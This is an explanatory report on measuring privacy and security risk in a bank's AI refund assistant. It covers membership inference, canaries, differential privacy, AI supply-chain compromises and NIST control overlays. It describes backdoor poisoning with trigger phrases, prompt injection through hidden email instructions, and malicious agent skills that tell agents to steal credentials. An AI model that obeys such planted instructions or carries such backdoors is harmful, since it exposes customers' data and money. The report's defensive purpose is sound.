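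Fine-tuned models are closer to the bank's case because each letter is part of a much smaller training set. *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models* (2026) reports AUCs of 0.49 to 0.59 for a group of earlier attacks. At a 10% false positive rate, they identified between 9.7% and 17.5% of members, while guessing would identify 10%. If the bank had trained on letters from 10,000 of its million customers, the best of these attacks would flag 1,750 of them along with 99,000 others, so fewer than 2% of the flagged customers would have letters in the training set.

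That should reassure the bank only a little. A false-positive rate of 10% is a hundred times higher than 0.1%, so these figures don't show whether an attack like A could identify a few customers with unusual letters. A low score may also mean only that the attack was poor. The bank can run the test on its own fine-tuning data because it knows which letters it used, but not on the vendor's original training data, since most developers do not disclose their sources.

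### Extraction

In an extraction test, the tester gives the model the opening of a training document, often 50 tokens, and checks whether it continues with the next 50 exactly. The metric is the share of documents for which it does. Running the same test on documents the model never saw helps show how many it can complete without having memorized them. If the model completes 10 of 5,000 training letters and 8 of 5,000 letters it never saw, most of the 10 completions are probably stock phrases, such as sentences about opening hours.

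Exact matching misses some leaks. A model that gives a customer's phone number in a new sentence has exposed her without reproducing her letter. Testers can therefore plant "canaries", invented secrets that appear nowhere else. The bank might add to one letter the sentence "My reference is 48210736", then compare how likely the model finds that number with how likely it finds the other eight-digit numbers. If *N* is the number of possible secrets, the result is

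exposure = log₂ *N* − log₂(rank of the planted secret).

With 100 million possible numbers, a canary in the middle of the model's ranking has an exposure of 1 bit, which is what chance would give. A canary that ranks first has an exposure of 26.6 bits, and an attacker who tried numbers in the model's order would find it on the first guess. A canary that ranks 1,000th has an exposure of 16.6 bits, and the attacker would need 1,000 guesses to find it, compared with an average of 50 million without the model.

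The bank can also plant some canaries once and others ten times to see how much repetition affects memorisation. This makes MS-2.10-003 useful for privacy, although NIST tagged it with harmful bias. Removing duplicates helps because models tend to memorise repeated text, but NIST warns that memorisation can be a problem even for data that appear in only a few training samples. One practical obstacle to the test is that a vendor may not let the bank see the probabilities the model assigns to words.

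Hayes and colleagues found that the relationship between the success of membership inference attacks and related privacy metrics is less straightforward than earlier work suggested. A bank should therefore not skip extraction tests because membership inference attacks performed poorly, or skip membership inference tests because extraction attacks performed poorly.

### Differential privacy

These tests all use particular attacks, and a better attack might do more damage. Differential privacy sets a mathematical limit on what any attacker can learn about one person from a result, regardless of their skill or what else they know.

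For example, an employee asks the bank's reporting tool how many customers of one branch are in default and gets 412. He asks again, leaving out customers born on 3 May 1954, and gets 411. If he can identify the branch's only customer with that birthday, he now knows that she is in default. In the Playbook, NIST suggests monitoring internal queries for patterns that isolate a person's record in this way. Differential privacy addresses the problem by adding a small random number to each answer, so that a difference of one does not prove she is in default.

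A procedure is differentially private if

Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε · Pr[*M*(*D*′) ∈ *S*] + δ.

- *D* and *D*′ are two data sets that differ only in one person's data.
- *M* is the randomised procedure, such as a noisy count or the training of a model, and *M*(*D*) is its result.
- *S* is any set of possible results, and Pr is the probability that the result falls within it.
- ε (epsilon) is the privacy loss. With ε = 0 and δ = 0 the person's data make no difference at all, and with ε = 1 they can make a result at most e, or about 2.7, times as likely.
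- δ (delta) is a small allowance for results that break this limit.

The inequality must hold for every such pair of data sets, in both directions, and for every *S*. To train a model this way, engineers usually cap how much any one example can change the model at each step and then add random noise.

The formula limits how well membership inference can work. Let *S* be the set of results that would make an attacker answer "member". The probability of a result in *S* is the attacker's true-positive rate if the person's letter was in the data, and the false-positive rate if it wasn't. With negligible δ, the true-positive rate can be at most e^ε times the false-positive rate. At ε = 1 and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the attacker can identify at most 2.72 × 0.1%, or about 0.27%, of members.

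| ε | Most members he can identify at 0.1% false positives | At 0.001% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27% | 0.0027% |
| 4 | 5.5% | 0.055% |
| 8 | No useful limit | 3% |

At ε = 8 the multiplier is about 2,981, and 2,981 × 0.1% is more than 100%, so the formula sets no limit on an attacker's success at a 0.1% false-positive rate. It still limits an attacker who can accept only one false positive in 100,000, but most people would not call that strong protection. An attacker would not necessarily succeed, because the formula gives only an upper bound. A measured attack gives a lower bound, and at large values of ε the two can be very far apart. A bank with ε = 8 therefore still needs the attack tests, while one with ε = 1 depends on them much less.

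### Checking a vendor's guarantee

Large technology companies and the US Census Bureau use differential privacy, but NIST points out that a lack of standards makes claims about it hard to judge. A vendor might promise that its software makes it impossible to re-identify anyone in a database. *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (NIST SP 800-226; Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025) aims to help organisations assess such promises. NIST published the final version on 6 March 2025, with accompanying programming notebooks. According to Digital Policy Alert's *National Institute of Standards and Technology adopted guidelines for evaluating differential privacy*, the guidelines arrange the main considerations and potential hazards in a "differential privacy pyramid".

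Several hazards follow from the definition, and a bank can turn them into questions for the vendor:

1. What are ε and δ? "Impossible to re-identify" is not a value of either. If δ is one in a million and the bank has a million customers, a procedure that publishes one random customer's entire file can satisfy the formula.
2. Does the guarantee protect a letter or a customer? If ε = 1 applies to each letter, a customer who wrote ten letters may have only ε = 10.
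3. How often will the vendor use the same data? Losses add up, so ten training runs at ε = 1 can cost as much as ε = 10.
4. Which step does it cover? Private fine-tuning does nothing for the vendor's original training data, or for the bank's own copies of the letters.
5. Has anyone attacked the finished system? If the vendor claims ε = 1 and a large, careful test identifies 2% of members at 0.1% false positives, the software has a fault, because the mathematics allows only 0.27%.

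NIST also plans a public registry of differential privacy deployments, which could show a bank what values other organisations have settled for.

The protection reduces accuracy. With ε = 1, the standard method adds noise with a standard deviation of about 1.4 to a count. That hardly matters for 412 defaults in a city branch, but it could turn a village's 2 defaults into 0 or 4. NIST notes that this loss of accuracy can also affect fairness. In model training, the cap and the noise tend to remove what is unusual, which might include the way customers write in a minority language. A bank should therefore measure the assistant's accuracy for small groups as well as overall, both before and after adding the protection.

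It could also leave the letters out of training and let the assistant look up each file when needed. That removes one risk but makes the assistant's access to live records more important.

### Data that the running system can reach

Privacy scores for training data don't measure access rights at run time. The bank could fine-tune its assistant with ε = 1, pass every extraction test, and still give the assistant a database login that opens any customer's file. The assistant could then reveal a customer's balance without having memorized it.

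To measure this, testers create accounts with invented customers and balances. They log in as one customer and try to obtain another's data by asking directly, pretending to be a spouse, and sending emails with hidden instructions. They then count how often the assistant opens the wrong customer's file and how often it reveals something from it. In 2,000 attempts, 40 wrongly opened files and 6 disclosures would give an unauthorised access rate of 2% and a disclosure rate of 0.3%. The bank should worry more about the access rate, because in the other 34 cases only the model's choice of words kept the data private, and a better-written email might have changed that choice. If the payment and account software enforced least privilege, the unauthorised access rate would be zero whatever the model did.

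Testers have to check every route by which data can leave, including emails the assistant sends and web addresses it opens, because an attacker would often prefer these to a reply on the customer's screen. A search for the exact balance would also miss an answer like "a little over four hundred dollars". Testers should report the attack success rate with the number of people affected, since a reply that lists 10,000 accounts and a reply that reveals one balance each count as one success.

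An assistant that searches the bank's documents for employees can expose sensitive information even if it respects each employee's permissions perfectly. Suppose somebody shared a salary spreadsheet with the whole company years ago. Few people would have found it by browsing, but now anyone who asks the assistant what a colleague earns may get an answer, and a test of the assistant would record no violation. The bank therefore has to measure the permissions themselves, for instance by counting the sensitive documents that a junior clerk's account can open. A leakage rate from another company's assistant is of little use to the bank because it depends so much on that company's files and permissions.

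Leakage tests also miss what the assistant infers about customers, and NIST notes that even a wrong inference can harm someone. To find these inferences, reviewers would have to read a sample of real conversations and look for anything the assistant says about a customer's health, religion or family that the customer never told it.

That review requires logs, which contain private data themselves. If the bank keeps the full text of 10,000 conversations a day for 90 days, a thief who reaches the log gets 900,000 of them. Keeping them for a week cuts that to 70,000, but a customer may not notice a wrongful disclosure for a month, by which time the bank will have deleted the evidence. A reasonable compromise is to delete the full text soon but keep a record of which account opened which file, and when, for much longer, without the file's contents. Staff could then still work out whose data an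 attacker reached. The assistant should have no access to the log, or an attacker's email could make it reveal other customers' conversations.

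## 2025 and 2026: measuring value-chain risk

The bank can restrict what its assistant opens, but other organisations made most of the assistant. A vendor trained the language model, outside programmers wrote much of the software around it, and a cloud company runs the computers. NIST's Generative AI Profile calls the resulting risk "value chain and component integration" and describes it as the use of third-party components that nobody can trace or inspect. The risk includes improperly obtained or badly cleaned data and poor vetting of suppliers. If the assistant starts approving refunds it used to refuse, the cause could be a new version of the model, a changed policy document or a faulty library. Each may come from a different supplier, and NIST notes that it can be difficult to tell which one is responsible.

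### The subcategories on third parties

Three categories in NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) cover suppliers. Under GOVERN 6, an organisation has policies for third-party risks, including the infringement of other people's rights, and contingency plans for failures in high-risk third-party systems. Under MAP 4, it maps the risks and benefits of every component and documents its controls on each component. Under MANAGE 3, it keeps monitoring what it has acquired, including pre-trained models.

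The profile has 41 actions for these categories, but none for MAP 4.2, which covers internal controls for components. NIST suggests, for example, that organisations keep a list of approved suppliers (GV-6.1-007), look for over-reliance on a third party (GV-6.2-001) and test for poisoned data and malware (MG-3.1-002). Only 20 of the 41 actions carry the value-chain tag. GV-6.1-006, a contract clause that lets the customer evaluate a supplier's processes, lacks the tag but may be the most useful action for a bank that rents its model.

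Few of the actions specify a quantity to measure. The table suggests some for the refund assistant.

| Link in the chain | What could go wrong | What the bank can measure |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Hidden behaviour, or an unannounced change | Days between a change and the vendor's notice |
| Fine-tuning data | Letters planted by a fraudster | Share of letters from verified customers, and the most from any one sender |
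| Retrieval database (the documents the assistant searches) | A false or outdated refund policy | Share of documents with a named owner and a current approval |
| Open-source libraries | Known flaws or a malicious update | Number of serious known flaws, and days taken to fix them |
| Tool connectors, which link the model to email and payments | More access than the task needs | Permissions granted but never used |
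| Cloud host | An outage | Hours needed to restore the service elsewhere |

### Signatures

A hash is a short string calculated from a file. Changing one character of the file changes the hash, so the bank can record the hash of each file it approves and reject any file whose hash doesn't match. To show who published the file, the supplier signs the hash with a secret key, and customers check the signature with a matching public key. Both checks work for software and for a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. The bank can then measure the share of its installed files that match an approved hash and have a valid signature.

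Even if every file had a valid provenance attestation, a signed record of how it was built, the files might not be safe. In May 2026 attackers took over the release process of TanStack, a family of web-programming libraries, and published 84 malicious package versions with valid attestations, according to The Hacker News' *Mini Shai-Hulud Worm Compromises TanStack, Mistral AI, Guardrails AI & More Packages* (2026). The records were accurate because the attackers had used TanStack's own build system. The same campaign reached packages from Mistral AI, which develops language models, and Guardrails AI. A bank that checked these records before installing TanStack could still have installed a program that steals passwords.

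### Bills of materials for AI

A software bill of materials (SBOM) is a list of the components in a piece of software. When researchers find a flaw in a library, a company with good SBOMs can quickly find every system that uses that library. In the profile, NIST suggests requesting SBOMs from suppliers of generative AI.

On 12 May 2026 the US cybersecurity agency CISA and its partners in the other G7 countries and the EU released guidance on what a software bill of materials (SBOM) for an AI system should contain (CISA, 2026). The guidance recommends 50 fields in seven groups, in addition to those of an ordinary SBOM (G7 Cybersecurity Working Group, 2026).

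| Group | Fields | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata | 10 | Who compiled the list, when and with what tool |
| System | 9 | Components, data flows and use of customers' data |
| Models | 13 | Version, producer, hash, training method and known limitations |
| Datasets | 10 | Origin, hash, sensitivity and licence |
| Infrastructure | 2 | Supporting software, and a link to a hardware list |
| Security | 4 | Controls, certifications and known vulnerabilities |
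| Performance indicators | 2 | Robustness to attack, and uptime |

The hash field should read "unknown" if the person compiling the list cannot access the model file, which will be common when a bank lists a rented model. Even if the vendor supplied a hash, the bank would have no file to compare it with. The working group also considered a field for how autonomously a system acts but left it out, partly because countries may handle autonomy differently. A complete list for the refund assistant might therefore not show that the assistant can pay refunds without staff approval.

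A vendor that fills in 45 of the 50 fields can advertise its list as 90% complete, even if the missing five are the model's hash, the origin and hash of its training data, its known vulnerabilities and its security test results. A bank needs those five more than the name of the tool that produced the list. The working group warns that an SBOM does not improve security enough on its own, and that companies have to connect it to vulnerability scanners and security advisories.

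The guidance is voluntary, whereas parallel obligations in the EU's AI Act will be binding once they take effect, according to Morgan Lewis' *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026). In July 2026 CISA and agencies in other countries also published new minimum elements for SBOMs in general. These replace a US list from 2021 and cover AI software and software as a service, according to the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Joint guidance on minimum elements for a software bill of materials* (2026). SBOMs for both kinds of software may need further fields, according to the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026). A bank buying an AI system can reasonably ask for the information in both the general list and the G7's additions.

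### Malicious updates in 2026

An SBOM helps most with flaws that somebody has already reported, but in the best-documented attacks on AI software in 2026, the malicious version was new.

LiteLLM is a library that lets a program send requests to many different language models through one interface. On 24 March, a criminal group called TeamPCP published two versions that stole passwords and cloud credentials and installed a backdoor. *Malicious LiteLLM versions linked to TeamPCP supply chain attack* (Paganini, 2026) reports that the group probably got in through Trivy, a security scanner. A company's supply chain therefore includes the security tools it uses to check that chain.

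Integrity360's *When security scanners become the weapon* puts the second malicious release at 10:52 UTC. Researchers discovered the attack 56 minutes later, when a mistake in the malware crashed their system, and the PyPI package registry blocked LiteLLM at 13:38. A more competent attacker might have gone undetected for much longer. LiteLLM's advice covers anyone who installed or upgraded the package between 10:39 and 16:00, according to VPNCentral's *LiteLLM PyPI breach exposed AI credentials after attackers pushed malicious versions*.

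The security company Endor Labs reports that LiteLLM has over 95 million downloads a month, or about 400,000 in an average three-hour period. That figure is not a count of victims, because automated systems download the same package repeatedly, and a company that had set its software to use a specific older version would not have received the new ones.

In October, hackers used stolen GitHub access tokens to publish malicious versions of LiteLLM, the second attack on its users (Arghire, 2026, *LiteLLM Compromised in Fresh Supply Chain Attack*). The same month, attackers added malware to a package from Tensorlake, whose platform runs AI agents in isolation. Researchers caught it about 11 minutes after publication, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Shai-Hulud Burrows Into The Software Supply Chain* (2026). The package averages about 12,000 downloads a week, or roughly 13 every 11 minutes. Tensorlake's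 isolation did not protect people who installed the package, because the malware ran on their own computers during installation.

These cases show a weakness in a common security measure, the percentage of systems with up-to-date patches. A bank that installed every update within the hour would score very well and might have installed the March LiteLLM malware. Waiting a week before installing new versions would have avoided both the March attack and the Tensorlake one. But the bank would then leave known flaws open for a week, so it needs a faster route for urgent security fixes, with a person checking each one. It should report the delays for routine updates and urgent fixes separately.

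Waiting does not protect against a patient attacker. Zenity Labs, a security company, found attackers copying "skills", sets of instructions that extend what an AI agent can do, and publishing the copies in a public registry. The copies were harmless until they had built up downloads, when the attackers added instructions for the agent to steal credentials. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reports that one family of skills had more than 1.7 million installs, though fewer separate users. The bank should therefore approve a particular version of each of the assistant's connectors by its hash and review every change, however long it has used the connector.

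Official marketplaces also need checking. Arghire's *Malicious Claude Code Extension Served in Cursor Supply Chain Attack* (2026) reports that in November someone published a malicious extension for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, in the marketplace of the code editor Cursor. AI systems can also help introduce malicious components. Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious npm Dependency Linked to AI Assisted Commit Targets Crypto Wallets* describes a malicious package that entered a trading agent's code in February 2026 through a change reportedly co-written by Anthropic's Claude Opus.

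Attackers can use stolen passwords for weeks or months after a victim removes a malicious package, the security company CloudSEK warns in Business Standard's *Hackers target AI supply chains as stolen tokens fuel new cyber threat*. The time taken to replace every exposed credential is therefore a better measure of recovery than the time taken to delete the package. Staff should disconnect an infected computer before cancelling any stolen tokens, because the Tensorlake malware could, in some circumstances, wipe a user's files when somebody cancelled one.

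### 250 poisoned documents

The base model's training data is harder to check than its software. Researchers had usually assumed that an attacker must control some percentage of the data, which would make large models harder to poison because they train on more text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*.

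The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. Each document contained some ordinary text, a trigger phrase and then gibberish. The attack succeeded if a model wrote gibberish after seeing the trigger and normal text otherwise. It failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter models, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

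A standard that limited bad data to 0.1% would therefore be far too loose. For the largest models, it would allow about 155,000 bad documents of the same length, roughly 600 times as many as the attack needed.

Inspection also gets harder as the data grows. If a fraudster has planted 250 letters among 100,000, an employee who reads 1,000 at random has a 92% chance of finding at least one. If the 250 were planted in a web-sized collection of 260 million documents, the employee's chance would be about 0.1%.

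The largest model in the experiment was small by commercial standards, and producing gibberish is much simpler than paying a particular person. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoors survive the training that turns a raw model into an assistant, and they describe earlier evidence on this as inconclusive. In a related experiment, more training on clean data gradually weakened a backdoor.

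They also poisoned the fine-tuning of two finished models, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. For Llama, the number of poisoned examples again mattered much more than their share, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. This is closer to the bank's situation, but the researchers wrote both the request and the harmful reply. A fraudster who only sends letters does not control the staff's answers, so he would also need staff to grant refunds in response to letters containing his odd phrase. The bank can make that harder by excluding letters from unverified senders from the training data and limiting how many it uses from one person.

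Testing the finished model is a weak defence, because ordinary tests don't include the trigger and the poisoned model passes them. Testers can't realistically guess the trigger either. Three-word phrases drawn from 10,000 common words have a trillion possibilities, and trying them all at 1,000 a second would take more than 30 years. Near misses don't lead testers to the phrase, since the poisoned models in the fine-tuning experiments mostly behaved normally when the phrase was slightly different. Specialists with the training data and weights can search in other ways, but a customer who rents the model has neither.

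### Dependence and notice of changes

A bank with two model vendors may still depend on one supplier if both vendors use the same cloud host. To measure this dependence, the bank has to trace each vendor's own suppliers, then switch off the main service in a rehearsal and time the recovery. NIST suggests testing fallbacks, including manual processing (GV-6.2-006). If the bank pays 10,000 refunds a week and staff need five minutes for each, manual processing would take about 21 full-time employees, so a plan that assigns four would not work.

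To measure its risk from model changes, the bank can subtract the time it needs to repeat its tests from the vendor's notice period. If the vendor gives seven days' notice and testing takes 14, the bank must either run an untested model for a week or suspend the assistant. The bank can look for unannounced changes by running the same few hundred emails through the assistant every morning and comparing the results with earlier ones. The time it takes to detect a change shows how much the bank relies on the vendor to announce changes.

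### Testing a vendor's model

The vendor can inspect the weights and training data, compare the model before and after each stage of training, and try attacks with its safeguards switched off. The bank can only send text and read the replies. It can measure how often its own malicious test emails succeed, but for hidden behaviour it has to rely on the vendor's attestations, the contract and outside auditors.

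An attestation is only as reliable as the vendor's own checks. Contracts can require notice of changes and incidents, and NIST suggests checking for terms that shift liability in unexpected ways (GV-6.2-007). If the contract limits compensation to $100,000, the vendor would cover less than a sixth of the $648,000 that one successful night of fraud could cost without a daily ceiling. An auditor's report can establish, for instance, that the vendor controls who may alter its training data, but these audits don't usually include a search for backdoors.

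Vendors have good reasons to withhold details. The choice and mixture of training data is a trade secret, and NIST accepts that transparency has to be balanced against protecting trade secrets (GV-1.2-001). A precise description of components and filters would help an attacker choose a method. Training data can contain personal information that the vendor may not be free to share. Supporting separate audits by a thousand customers would be expensive, and most customers could do little with billions of documents.

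Customers reply that they bear the losses and have to explain them to their supervisors. Secrecy does little against a poisoner, who already knows what he planted. Souly and colleagues defended publishing their results partly on the grounds that an attacker has to choose the poisoned documents before the defender inspects the data and the model. When a customer rents a model, only the vendor can make that inspection, and the customer may never learn whether it did. Much of what a bank needs, such as dates of model changes, incident reports and the number of attacks in a security test, is also less sensitive than the training recipe.

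The vendors have a convincing case against giving every customer the weights and data, but a much weaker one against giving them to a few outside testers bound by confidentiality. These testers could examine the model once for all its customers and publish their methods, the version they tested and what they could not access. Where no such test exists, the bank should record hidden behaviour as an unmeasured risk, as MEASURE 1.1 recommends, and set the assistant's permissions on the assumption that it might contain a backdoor.

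## August 2025 onwards: NIST drafts security controls for AI systems

A bank that suspects its vendor's model contains a hidden backdoor needs safeguards that work even when the model misbehaves. The AI RMF and the Generative AI Profile recommend measuring this risk but don't list such safeguards in detail. In the webinar *Learn about the New NIST SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI*, NIST staff Pillitteri and Vassilev (2025) said that existing guidelines were often very high-level, and that organisations needed guidelines that assessors could check consistently.

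NIST expected the controls for AI systems to be largely the same as those for any other software. Many organisations already use the SP 800-53 catalogue and have people who know how to assess its controls, so NIST chose to adapt the catalogue instead of writing a new one. NIST also continued its work on measurement, and released its TEVV-Athlon draft a year later.

### What an overlay is

NIST already publishes baselines, which are standard selections of controls from SP 800-53 for systems rated low, moderate or high. An overlay adapts a selection to one technology, industry or use. Its writer can add, remove or reword controls, set values that NIST left for organisations to choose, and explain how a control applies. Any group can write an overlay. NIST notes that organisations are not required to use its overlays for AI.

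Pillitteri and Vassilev proposed four steps. An organisation picks a use case, assesses the security risks that AI brings to it, chooses and adapts controls for those risks, and compares these controls with the ones already in place. The last step can save a lot of work. A bank that already encrypts its stored files, for example, can protect a model's weights in the same way.

### The five use cases

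On 14 August 2025, NIST released a concept paper for its project Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems. The paper proposed five use cases, which NIST later assigned to four planned reports. A fifth report, IR 8605, would explain the method. On 20 October 2026, NIST renamed the project Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems but did not change the documents it had already issued.

| Use case | Planned report | Example at the bank |
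|---|---|---|
| Using and fine-tuning predictive AI | IR 8605A | The model that scores card payments for fraud |
| Adapting and using generative AI | IR 8605B | A tool that summarises documents for staff |
| Security controls for AI developers | IR 8605C | The vendor that trains the language model |
| Using a single AI agent | IR 8605D | The refund assistant |
| Using several agents together | IR 8605D | The assistant and a second agent that reviews its refunds |

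The refund assistant runs on a generative model, but the generative use case in the September webinar covered tools for an organisation's own staff. The assistant pays customers, so it fits better under agents.

For developers, NIST plans to link SP 800-53 to two of its other publications, according to its *COSAiS Use Cases*. SP 800-218A describes secure development practices for generative AI and for large general-purpose models that could also serve harmful ends. It identifies which parts of a model matter most for security and how to protect them. AI 800-1, which is still a draft, deals with the misuse of such models. A bank that rents its model would not apply these controls itself but could ask the vendor which are in place.

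### The outline for predictive AI

For a workshop on 14 January 2026, NIST (2026) released an annotated outline of the predictive overlay. It covers two business tasks, predicting when equipment will need maintenance and screening job applicants' CVs. NIST started from its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, matched the attacks to controls, identified the controls an organisation should already have, and adapted the selection to the two tasks.

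The outline contains adapted text for 11 controls and the names of 48 more that NIST may include. NIST assumes that the AI system rates as moderate and that the organisation already has the whole moderate baseline in place. That assumption would not hold for a bank whose account records would rate high if leaked. NIST asked reviewers for alternatives to it. Six of the 11 controls are not in the moderate baseline, so an organisation that has only that baseline would have to add them.

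NIST adapted the 11 controls without changing any of their requirements, and filled in a blank in only one. Otherwise it added to the discussion, the explanatory text that accompanies each control. For example, under AC-06 (least privilege), it explains that the control applies to AI agents and other software as well as people, and suggests giving each automated service its own identity. An assessor may use this explanation when deciding what to look for, but a bank can disregard it without breaching the control's wording.

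The control with the filled blank is RA-05, on scanning systems for vulnerabilities.

| Part of RA-05 | In SP 800-53 | In the outline |
|---|---|---|
| How often to scan | The organisation decides | At deployment, after significant changes to the model or pipeline, and at intervals based on the organisation's risk assessment |
| What to scan | The system and the applications it hosts | The same, with attention to machine-learning libraries, model files and changing computing resources |

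The pipeline is the software that prepares the data, trains the model and puts it into service. Suppose the bank retrains its card-fraud model every month and changes the pipeline twice a year. Under the original wording, it could satisfy this part of the control by choosing to scan every three months, or four times a year. Under the new wording, it needs at least 14 scans a year if it counts all 12 retrainings and both pipeline changes as significant.

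An assessor would use the three methods of SP 800-53A:

- **Examine.** She compares the dates of the 14 changes with the dates of the scan reports. If only 11 changes have a scan, she marks the statement "other than satisfied".
- **Interview.** She asks the engineers who decides whether a change is significant. NIST left the word undefined, so the bank could call its monthly retraining routine and avoid most of the scans. She should ask for the criteria in writing.
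- **Test.** She installs a library with a known flaw in a copy of the system and checks whether the scanner reports it.

This gives her a clear finding and a useful measure, 79% (11 of 14). But a scanner looks for known software flaws and would not detect an evasion attack on the fraud model.

SA-15(01), an enhancement (an optional addition to a control), comes closer to that problem. It requires a developer to define quality metrics at the start and provide evidence of meeting them. In the outline, NIST suggests that the metrics include resilience against known types of attack, and says it does not expect organisations to deploy a model that fails to meet them. This is stricter than MEASURE 2.7 of the AI RMF, under which an organisation only has to evaluate and document security. The organisation still decides what counts as passing, and a test of known attacks can badly understate how well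 new attacks work, as CAISI's hijacking test showed.

### MITRE's SAFE-AI

Kressel, Perrella and colleagues (2025) matched SP 800-53 controls to threats against AI in *SAFE-AI*, four months before NIST's concept paper. They work at MITRE, a non-profit organisation that does research for the US government, but the report is not government policy. They wrote it partly because NIST had not yet published such guidance.

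They divide a system into four elements: the environment it runs in, the software platform, the model and the data. They take threats from MITRE's ATLAS, a public collection of attack techniques against AI systems, and list the relevant controls for each threat under each element. They also identify 100 controls that AI may affect, and supply questions for assessors to ask system owners.

Unlike the outline, SAFE-AI has a column for residual risk, the risk that remains after the controls are in place. For model poisoning, Kressel and colleagues warn that attacks may escape even vigilant monitoring and testing. They also say that if a model changes after exposure to sensitive information, its owner should treat the model itself as sensitive. Under this rule, a bank that fine-tuned its assistant on letters from customers in default would have to guard the model's weights as carefully as the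 letters.

Kressel and colleagues also cover rented models, where the vendor and the bank usually split responsibility for a control. The vendor may control who can alter the weights, while the bank controls which of its staff and programs can use the model. Each could assume that the other has covered a gap, so the bank should record who is responsible for each part.

Comparing SAFE-AI with NIST's webinar shows how much the choice of controls depends on judgement. In SAFE-AI, Kressel and colleagues list one control for model poisoning, on supply-chain processes, and treat poisoned data as a separate threat with its own controls. In the webinar, Pillitteri and Vassilev list 11 controls for model poisoning in an illustrative example and indicate that there are more. An assessor using only one of these lists would examine very different safeguards from an assessor using the other.

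### The Cyber AI Profile

NIST is also writing a Cyber AI Profile for people who run whole security programmes, while the overlays are for those who configure and assess systems. NIST released a preliminary draft, *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), on 16 December 2025. The profile builds on NIST's Cybersecurity Framework (CSF) 2.0, a voluntary list of 106 security outcomes under six functions: Govern, Identify, Protect, Detect, Respond and Recover. The outcomes are broader than controls, and NIST links each one to the SP 800-53 controls that help achieve it.

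Megas and colleagues consider each outcome under three focus areas. *Secure* covers protecting AI systems, such as the refund assistant. *Defend* covers using AI for security work, such as sorting thousands of alerts. *Thwart* covers attackers who use AI, for example to write convincing fake emails to the bank's staff.

Megas and colleagues give each outcome a priority from 1 (high) to 3 (foundational) in each area. Under GV.OC-05, for instance, an organisation understands and communicates which services it depends on. This outcome has priority 1 for Secure, 2 for Defend and 3 for Thwart. For the bank, it would mean knowing what stops if the refund assistant fails, and making sure staff know how to recognise the assistant's mistakes. Megas and colleagues acknowledge that assigning the priorities was "a subjective exercise".

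NIST received more than 1,400 comments. Its preferred option in *Topics for Community Discussion* (2026), written for a working session that April, was to drop the priorities. They vary by industry, may quickly become outdated, and could clash with those in other profiles. A low priority could also make it harder for a security team to justify spending on something its organisation badly needs. These are good reasons, but without priorities a small firm would have to find its own starting point among 106 outcomes, and participants at the January workshop wanted practical help for smaller organisations and those overwhelmed by AI.

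The other main dispute was over the phrase "standard cybersecurity practices apply", which Megas and colleagues used wherever they found nothing specific to AI. It suits some outcomes, since encrypting model weights is no different from encrypting other stored data. Commenters objected that language models bring prompt attacks, model theft and training-data risks that exceed standard controls. NIST proposed to write "No AI-specific cybersecurity program considerations were identified" instead. The new wording is more modest because it describes what NIST found. However, NIST's preferred definition of it still includes the claim that the existing security programme is sufficient for AI systems. An alternative definition included a reminder to apply safeguards to an AI system's "output and action channels", which for the refund assistant include the payment tool.

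In November, NIST's *Cyber AI Profile* page still gave the status as "Reviewing Comments". NIST planned to publish an initial public draft of the profile in 2026. NIST's *Cyber AI Profile Roadmap* (2025) then lists another workshop and possibly a second draft before the final version.

### Critical infrastructure

NIST is also planning a profile of the AI RMF for critical infrastructure, such as power grids and water systems. Sheh and Stanley (2026) set out its aims in *Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure Profile*, a two-page concept note of 7 April. The note gives resilience more prominence than the overlay outline does. Infrastructure operators often need systems that behave predictably, degrade gracefully and fail safely. The note's examples include an AI system that reduces its service in adverse conditions and alerts human supervisors, and a plant monitor that stays within the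 conditions for which its owners have verified it.

Financial services count as critical infrastructure in the United States, so the profile could eventually apply to the bank. A language model would have trouble behaving as predictably as the profile might demand, but the payment software around it can apply the same refund limits every time. Sheh and Stanley promise "measurable steps", but their note does not contain any measures yet.

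### Can a control be in place and the model still fail?

The main argument for overlays is that organisations can reuse their existing controls and assessment procedures. A bank with the moderate baseline already runs five of the 11 controls in NIST's outline. An assessor who checks scans of the bank's payment servers can check scans of its fraud model with the same procedure, and often the same tools. Kressel and colleagues also expect the assessment process to stay largely the same. Findings should become easier to compare too, at least where NIST sets the values that the controls leave open. For example, findings from two banks that both scan after every significant change should be easier to compare than findings from two banks that each chose their own metrics under the AI RMF.

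The main objection is that an assessor can find every control satisfied while an attacker can still fool the model. Three of the controls in the outline illustrate this.

One of the 48 candidates, CA-08, requires an organisation to run penetration tests at a frequency it chooses. An assessor can confirm that the bank ran them on time, but the bank would satisfy the control whether 1% or 81% of the attacks succeeded. The success rate would matter only if the bank had also set a limit on it, for example under SA-15(01).

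SI-19(06), another candidate, requires an organisation to apply differential privacy but sets no value for ε. A bank could comply with ε = 1 or with ε = 8, which protects customers far less. NIST could fix this by recommending a value, but so far it has listed only the control's name.

SI-03(08), on detecting unauthorised commands, is one of the 11 with adapted text. NIST suggests inspecting incoming data for system commands, much as software detects SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form. This works for commands with a fixed grammar but not for prompt injection in ordinary English, so NIST will need a different approach in the overlays for generative AI and agents.

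Defenders of overlays can argue that many of the controls, including least privilege, limit what a fooled model can do, and that a bank needs these most. That is a strong argument for those controls, but it doesn't justify measuring resistance to attack by the share of controls satisfied. A bank could satisfy 58 of the 59 controls in the outline (98%) and still lose heavily in an attack because the missing one was least privilege.

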